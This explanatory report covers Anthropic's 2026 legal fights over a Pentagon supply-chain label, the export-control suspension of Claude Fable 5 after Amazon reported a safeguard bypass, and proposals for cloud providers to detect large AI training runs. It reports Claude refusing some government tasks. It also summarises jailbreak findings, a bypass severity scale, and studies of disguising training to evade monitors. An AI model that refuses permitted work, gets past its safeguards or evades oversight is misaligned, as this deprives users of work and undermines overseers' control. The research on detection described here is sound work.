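Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges under section 3252 do not. One case went to that court and the other to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

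Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth's announcement. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and department rules assign such risk assessments to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

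The memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped defending this claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides whether to install it.

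The government had a reasonable argument that Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety was not its motive, because the company had campaigned for years and the department acted only when it refused a contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted similar limits for two years and had given Anthropic a high security clearance. Government lawyers had also said they feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, which suggests that accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk.

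Lin also found a breach of due process. Anthropic knew that the department disliked its terms, but it learned the factual grounds for the label only after it sued. The formal letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal a decision that had already taken effect. She accepted that the department could stop using Claude and buy another company's model.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

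In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the exclusion. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that Claude would work as needed. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Katsas concluded the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design.

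Lin had described similar incidents very differently. The government's main example of Claude refusing a task came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, but Amodei had told the department that the company did not object. These incidents are weak evidence that a supplier would secretly tamper with its product, though they might persuade a buyer to choose a different one.

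Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Rao were more worried that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. That worry applies to every developer's models, including those the department would buy instead.

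| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who might pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
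| Result | The section 3252 label, the contractor boycott and the government-wide ban are unlawful | The department may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different legal decisions, and because the D.C. Circuit has no authority over Lin's court, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The two courts' views of the First Amendment are hard to reconcile, and the Supreme Court may eventually have to resolve the disagreement. Meanwhile, the department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in department work, but it cannot enforce the boycott that threatened Anthropic's access to computing power.

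The government said it would appeal against Lin's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November.

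### When pressure becomes coercion

US law lets officials criticise a business and try to persuade it to drop a customer, but they may not threaten the business in order to suppress the customer's speech. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but the Court held that its veiled threats amounted to censorship. The publishers won the case even though the commission had written to their distributor rather than to them.

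In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), an appeals court applied the same principle to payment services. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site with sex adverts, and hinted that they might otherwise face legal trouble. Both companies cut off the site within days. Visa said it had not felt threatened, but the court gave this little weight because a company has reasons not to admit that an official frightened it. The court ordered Dart to stop pressuring the companies.

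In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused New York's insurance regulator of offering leniency to insurers that dropped it. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Courts commonly consider four things in such cases:

- the official's wording and tone
- the official's power over the business
- whether the business took the message as a threat
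- whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing

No single factor is decisive. Winning on this point may not bring compensation. On remand, an appeals court held in 2025 that the regulator was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

A customer must also show that the pressure caused its loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun before much of the pressure came. The plaintiffs could not link their losses to particular officials or show that they were likely to suffer the same harm again.

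### Testing the two cases

Lieberman's staff asked questions, and no public evidence shows that they threatened Amazon. As a committee chairman, he could hold hearings and propose laws, but he could not prosecute or fine the company himself. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), an appeals court found no coercion when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon criticising its promotion of a misleading book about Covid-19, partly because one senator could not punish Amazon alone.

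WikiLeaks would also have had to show that government pressure caused Amazon to drop it. Amazon said WikiLeaks had violated its terms, and WikiLeaks had no access to Amazon's internal discussions. *Backpage* would have helped WikiLeaks argue that Amazon's denial was not conclusive, but WikiLeaks would still have needed evidence of a threat. On the public record, Lieberman's intervention looks more like persuasion than coercion, even though he got what he wanted.

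Hegseth's boycott looks like coercion on all four factors. He gave an order, and he controlled contracts that the companies wanted to keep. Law firms warned their clients that they might need to reconsider dealing with Anthropic, and he clearly implied that companies could lose military work if they did not comply. Causation was easier to show than in *Murthy*, because the order was public and named Anthropic. But Lin treated the free-speech claim as direct retaliation against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide whether Hegseth had coerced its suppliers. She cited *Vullo* for the point that the government can violate free speech by attacking a speaker's business relationships.

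A government that refuses to buy Claude is in a different position, because it can choose a model without contractual limits and tell contractors which products to use in work it is paying for. Contractors have some protection against losing government work because of their speech, but courts weigh it against the government's needs as a buyer. The reason for the exclusion therefore matters. The D.C. Circuit found that the department objected only to the contract term, which would make it much like any other dissatisfied customer. Lin found that it was punishing criticism, which could make even a decision about its own purchases unlawful.

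The government's right to choose suppliers does not extend to the chips that Amazon rents to Anthropic for civilian work. But an official could privately press Amazon to drop Anthropic, and AWS's standard terms would let Amazon do so immediately. A customer cut off this way might never learn who made the request.

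## Amazon's warning and the suspension of two Anthropic models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, resells its models, owns part of it and competes with it. Amazon reportedly took its concerns to the government, which would make it a whistleblower in Kraakman's terms. It did not withdraw any service from Anthropic.

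### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying system that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and sold it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps organisations find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Amazon was one of the programme's first partners.

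Most of the dates come from two Anthropic documents, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the day of the order, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), issued the day the government lifted it. Accounts of the talks before the order come mostly from unnamed people, especially those quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

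| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Public release |
| 11–12 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, speaks to senior officials | Unnamed sources, who disagree on details |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order | Anthropic's statement, and a copy of the letter obtained by Bloomberg |
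| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | Press reports |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for selected US organisations | Anthropic's timeline |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | Public statements by Anthropic and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for general use | Anthropic's timeline |

The partial restoration on 26 June covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

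### What Jassy told officials

Amazon has not publicly confirmed what Jassy told officials. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask a leading cloud provider for advice on security risks, and that Amazon does not share the details.

Amazon's researchers promptly told Anthropic what they had found, according to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. On 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding on a White House call arranged for another purpose. Officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent that day, and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Jassy told Bessent about the research, according to GeekWire.

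Other reports differ. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post by thezvi, quotes the Financial Times as saying that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday 12 June about leading models in general, not Anthropic's in particular. It also quotes a WIRED reporter whose White House source said that Jassy called Bessent on Friday specifically about Fable 5. If the Financial Times is right, someone else may have passed on the researchers' finding.

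Amazon was probably not the only company to raise concerns. A source told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who did so that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Axios reported calls from at least five other companies but did not name them. However, Anthropic understood that the government had received only one suspected bypass.

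Herrera and Nolan write that Jassy's call with Bessent set the events in motion, and the order came a day after the call they describe. But they also report, citing the Washington Post, that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had links to China. Amazon's warning may therefore have given officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already favoured.

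### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The government used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". In his letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

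The order applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Even checking each account holder's passport would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a company may have built a model into its own software, where a foreign employee can use it without logging in to Claude.

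Lutnick may have wanted this result. Citing people familiar with the call, The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Amodei told him the order meant Anthropic could not keep the model available, and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If those people are right, the government used a rule about foreigners to remove the model from the whole market.

Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular leading AI model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers that weren't designed for publicly available AI, especially where users send questions over the internet and never receive the model itself. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government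 lifted the controls without a court ruling on these arguments.

The government's order reached much further than any step Amazon could have taken alone. If Amazon had stopped reselling Fable 5, customers could still have bought it from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. The order removed it from all four. Anthropic kept its chips and its older models, so customers could switch to another model such as Claude Opus 4.8. But companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to change them at short notice.

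### Anthropic's objections and the administration's account

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said that, by the evening of 12 June, officials had described the suspected bypass to it only verbally. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

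Anthropic also disputed how serious Amazon's finding was. It said the bypass had produced only minor information that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could supply without a bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, every model could match the most serious result in Amazon's report, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Two security specialists also doubted that the finding was dangerous. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report, which Anthropic had shared with her. Andrew Morris, founder of GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the information was still far from dangerous.

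A harmless result does not prove that a bypass is harmless, because the same method might work on a more dangerous request. Anthropic's answer is that it set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests, to block many harmless requests as well. A narrow bypass may therefore get a user an answer to one of these harmless requests without unlocking anything dangerous. A universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

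The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre later examined the original safeguards and an improved version. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's emergency order restricting the model would be harder to justify, though the original safeguards could still have had a dangerous gap.

Anthropic's third objection was to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a law, a developer would know in advance what could get its model withdrawn and could dispute the evidence. In June, however, Anthropic could get the suspension lifted only by negotiating with the officials who had issued the order. Its technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks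 had stalled by the following Tuesday.

David Sacks, a White House adviser and co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the bypass, and that Amodei declined when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem. He denied that they were connected to earlier disputes, such as the one with the Pentagon. His statement is on the record but partly second-hand, because he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

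An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the warning that it considered Fable 5 a security threat. The accounts differ on how much time Anthropic had to consider the request, but neither suggests that it agreed to take the model down before the order arrived. The 90 minutes ended at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the letter came, so officials allowed some extra time. But the fix took about two weeks, so by Friday afternoon Anthropic could meet the demand only by withdrawing the model.

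Nolan (2026) lists suspected Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos during their talks about the bypass, so it was probably not part of the formal case against the company.

Sacks later opposed the kind of standing regulatory system that Anthropic wanted. In August he dismissed Amodei's ideas on regulation as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Yet the order he had defended in June required one company to get a licence, without published criteria for granting one.

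### Amazon as host, reseller, investor and competitor

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its listing documents describe much of its relationship with Amazon as it stood five months after the warning. Amazon had invested more money by then, but the same four roles already existed in June.

Anthropic must pay Amazon, as its host, at least $110 billion for computing power between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses that power, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers and keeps a fee. The marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026. Amazon could not sell Fable 5 during the suspension, but Anthropic still owed it the minimum payments.

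Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by June. Fortune (2026) reported estimates that Amazon's stake was in the mid-to-high teens in percent, worth about $135–160 billion. The final prospectus puts the stake at 14.6% when trading began. Amazon also has loans that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares. It can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing.

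These shares give Amazon no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally become voting shares only when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Amazon therefore could not have used shareholder votes to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

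Amazon has other forms of influence over Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some of Amazon's promised funding depends on targets for computing capacity, although the figures are redacted in the published contracts. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of rival developers they have invested in, and that they can see some of Anthropic's prices and may learn things that help them compete. Amazon, which sells its own Nova models, could use such information.

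The prospectus calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that they created the deep conflicts regulators had feared.

### Expert warning or conflict of interest

Amazon had good reasons to examine Fable 5. Its customers could buy the model through its cloud, and it had experience with Mythos from Project Glasswing. A reporter at WIRED wrote that Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems. At first, Amazon also seems to have acted as a responsible researcher would, by telling Anthropic promptly. It is defensible to also report a suspected security risk to the government, particularly if the developer seems too slow or too confident.

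Amazon's finances also make sabotage an unlikely motive. By the June estimates, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon well over $1 billion on paper. Taking Fable 5 off the market might have helped Nova a little, but customers could also have turned to OpenAI or Google, so Amazon had no obvious way to ensure it gained more than it lost.

A conflict of interest can still distort a decision even when nobody plans to harm a rival. Amazon sells cloud services to the government and had reason to stay on good terms with officials. thezvi cites an anonymous source who said the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5, but nobody has confirmed this. If this is true, Amazon was acting partly for the government when it tested its customer's model, and Anthropic would have had reason to want to know that at the time.

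Officials could have reduced the risk by asking independent specialists to test the finding before acting on it. Published accounts of 11 and 12 June mention no such test. Moussouris said days later that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Amazon has not published what Jassy said, so Anthropic cannot publicly challenge any mistake or exaggeration in it.

On the available evidence, Amazon probably gave a sincere warning about a finding that turned out to be minor. The finding showed that a supplier can spot a weakness the developer has missed. But Amazon found it by testing a finished model on public sale, which many other companies could have done. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether a cloud provider could detect a dangerous model while a customer was still training it.

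### The terms of Fable 5's return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic published these on 30 June:

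- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a wide release.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
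- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That wording suggests a licence more than a voluntary arrangement. An official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the June order as a business risk and warns that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

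Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. AI companies had no agreed way to tell a nuisance from an emergency, and governments had no agreed point at which to step in. The draft scores a bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
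- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily somebody else could find or obtain the method.

Amazon's finding would score low for capability gain if, as Anthropic's evidence indicates, weaker models could do the same things. The finding might score higher for discoverability, especially after press coverage. The June proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores, so two companies could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

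The scale would give a developer something concrete to argue about with a supplier or an official. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google would help write the standard for judging a company whose models compete with theirs, and the draft named no independent body to settle disputes. Anthropic promised more details soon, but no finished version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

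## The proposal to make cloud providers check and stop AI training

Amazon's researchers found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards by testing a finished model. Some AI policy researchers want cloud providers to step in earlier, before or during the training of a powerful model. A provider would verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, check what they do with it, and refuse or withdraw chips if they break the rules.

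In 2023, Microsoft called for one part of this proposal, know-your-customer (KYC) checks. These require a supplier to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before providing it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, then set out how the US government could require such checks. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and colleagues gave providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

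Egan and Heim began with a gap in US export controls, which at the time let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips that they could not legally buy. They opposed a blanket ban on these rentals because a cloud provider knows how much compute a customer is using and can switch it off at any time, whereas a supplier cannot recall a chip after exporting it.

### The banking model

US banks must identify their customers and the people who ultimately own or control them, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim would give cloud providers similar duties, but only for customers whose compute use reaches a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4.

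A customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and owners, and a broad description of its project. The provider would check these details against official registers and tell the government about any customer that fits an official "high-risk" profile. It would also track each customer's total compute, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end its access.

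The scheme would cover few customers. Providers usually know about orders this large in advance because they go through a sales team. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more. Screening the customers covered should cost much less than banks spend on fighting financial crime, which was an estimated $40.7 billion for US institutions in 2022.

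The history of banking gives some reason to doubt that cloud providers would do the checks. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers then learned to split up cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. The profiles could also flag honest customers. One suggested warning sign is a director or senior manager who holds a post at a research institution in a "country of concern", which would describe many ordinary scientists.

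### The four roles

| Role | What the provider receives | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | The customer's model, code and data, stored on its machines | Protects buildings, hardware and networks from theft and attack | Nothing as a matter of routine |
| Record keeper | Identity and payment details, and figures on chip use | Organises and keeps them | Whatever the law requires it to give a regulator |
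| Verifier | The customer's description of its work, and the same usage figures | Checks whether they match | Suspected violations, and answers to a regulator's requests |
| Enforcer | Evidence of a violation, from its own checks or from officials | Slows, limits or stops the customer's computing | A report to the regulator |

Providers already do much of the security work and record keeping. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Keeping records requires little new technology, because providers already track use to bill by the hour. If an AI system caused harm, investigators could use these records to trace who trained it.

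Verification requires more of the provider. Suppose that developers must report any training run above a certain size, and a customer says it used its chips to train several small models instead of one large one. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that description and report any mismatch to the regulator, which would investigate. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

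Providers can already enforce rules by closing an account, as AWS did with Parler, but they cannot yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification. A provider might act on intelligence from the police, and a breach it discovers itself might lead to a fine instead of a cut-off. The researchers want formal rules on when a developer can lose access to compute, and an appeals process.

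In the simplest kind of enforcement, the provider withholds the chips for training until the customer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. In Kraakman's terms, the provider is then acting as a bouncer. It would be acting as a chaperone if it judged a training run in progress, and how well it could do that depends on what it can see.

### What a provider can see without opening files

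Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what they collect.

| Information | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Almost never |
| Readings from the cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
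| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | Providers do not normally inspect it |

Billing records are the most reliable of these, and they show the most about a customer's plans. Someone who orders tens of thousands of AI chips with very fast connections between them probably intends to train a large model. Network traffic also helps identify training, because chips that train one model together exchange results in regular patterns and send little data elsewhere.

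Not every provider collects readings from individual machines, and some customers rent "bare metal", a machine on which they control all the software, though the provider still runs the network. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the provider could identify training from measurements at the network switches as well as on the chips.

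### Estimating the compute behind a model

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Take a customer that rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed:

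10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ at which a US executive order required developers to report to the federal government. The government rescinded that order in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), but California's law on frontier AI developers uses the same figure.

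The provider knows the exact number of chips and hours but has to estimate the share of peak speed the chips achieved. If that share was 30% or 50% instead of 40%, the total would be 2.3 or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, still between the two thresholds. Experiments create a larger uncertainty. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total compute use can be two to four times what goes into the final model. The final run in this example might therefore have used 0.8 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which could put it above or below the EU threshold. The provider can calculate only an upper limit on the compute used in any single run.

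Even specialists can get the arithmetic wrong. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 34% of peak performance, to reach 10²⁶ operations. By the formula above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶. A regulator that checked only orders of 60,000 or more chips would therefore miss some of the developers it meant to catch.

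### Questions the total does not answer

The customer with 10,000 chips would get the same bill whether it spent three months training one large model, training several small ones, or answering users' questions.

Even if the provider could establish that the customer had trained one large model, it would not know what the model can do. Compute is a rough guide to ability, which also depends on the training data and methods. Egan and Heim concede that some specialised models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing massive amounts of compute, and they leave those models to other safeguards.

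Safety is harder still to judge from outside. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might help. In this method, a sealed part of the chip runs the customer's code and issues signed evidence about the code without revealing it. A customer might use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated the method for this purpose. A regulator would still have to decide whether the test was any good. Specialists disputed how serious Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was, even though Amazon could test the model directly.

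### Telling training from other work

Researchers have made more progress on recognising training. Heim and colleagues cite a study whose software sorted AI workloads into ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers have mostly generated their workload data themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They also think even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

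Rahman and Tajdari tested a similar idea more widely. They ran 162 tasks on nine models of Nvidia chip, using up to eight chips at once, and recorded nine signals every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3.1% of the other work as training.

Training is recognisable because it uses roughly three times as much energy as running the same model on the same text. To learn from text, a model first processes it and then runs a second calculation to adjust its internal settings, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. A customer can spread this energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

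Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training and improved their detection software in response. The software caught the fewest cases, 43–87%, when a disguise was new to it and the people who designed the disguise had studied how an earlier version of the software worked. Once the researchers had trained the software on examples of a disguise, it caught every case.

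The signals in that study come from the chip's own sensors, so anybody who controls the machine's software might falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. Their software detected three of these at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48–88% of the time, which rose to at least 98% with an extra rule. A cloud provider could fit such probes more easily than an outside inspector, because it controls the building.

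Both studies taught the software what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that did not resemble it. This suits a scheme in which customers declare what they are doing. On one H200 with a small model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method can also fail without warning if someone has tampered with the original recording.

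Large training runs use thousands of chips, and none of these experiments used more than eight. Detection may be easier in larger runs, since Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips, partly by using the traffic between them. Changes in AI development could make detection harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and running a model may come to look more alike, and that developers increasingly make models more capable by using more compute when the models answer questions. A provider that monitored only training would miss those improvements.

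### Split runs, distant sites and cheaper training

A developer might stay below a threshold by dividing its training among several providers. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to train the next generation unnoticed, and few companies have enough chips. This argument is weaker for a developer that wants to exceed the threshold only slightly, since it would need far fewer providers. Providers could also monitor how fast each customer computes, which would reveal a customer with enough chips to cross the threshold within months before it does so.

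Providers would have to share information to notice a training run divided among them, and US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Egan and Heim think officials could solve this by publishing guidance, as they did for sharing warnings about cyberattacks. They also suggest cryptographic methods that let two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest. Rahman and Tajdari point out that sharing helps only if each provider can recognise training on its own chips. The error rates in their experiments therefore also affect how useful sharing would be.

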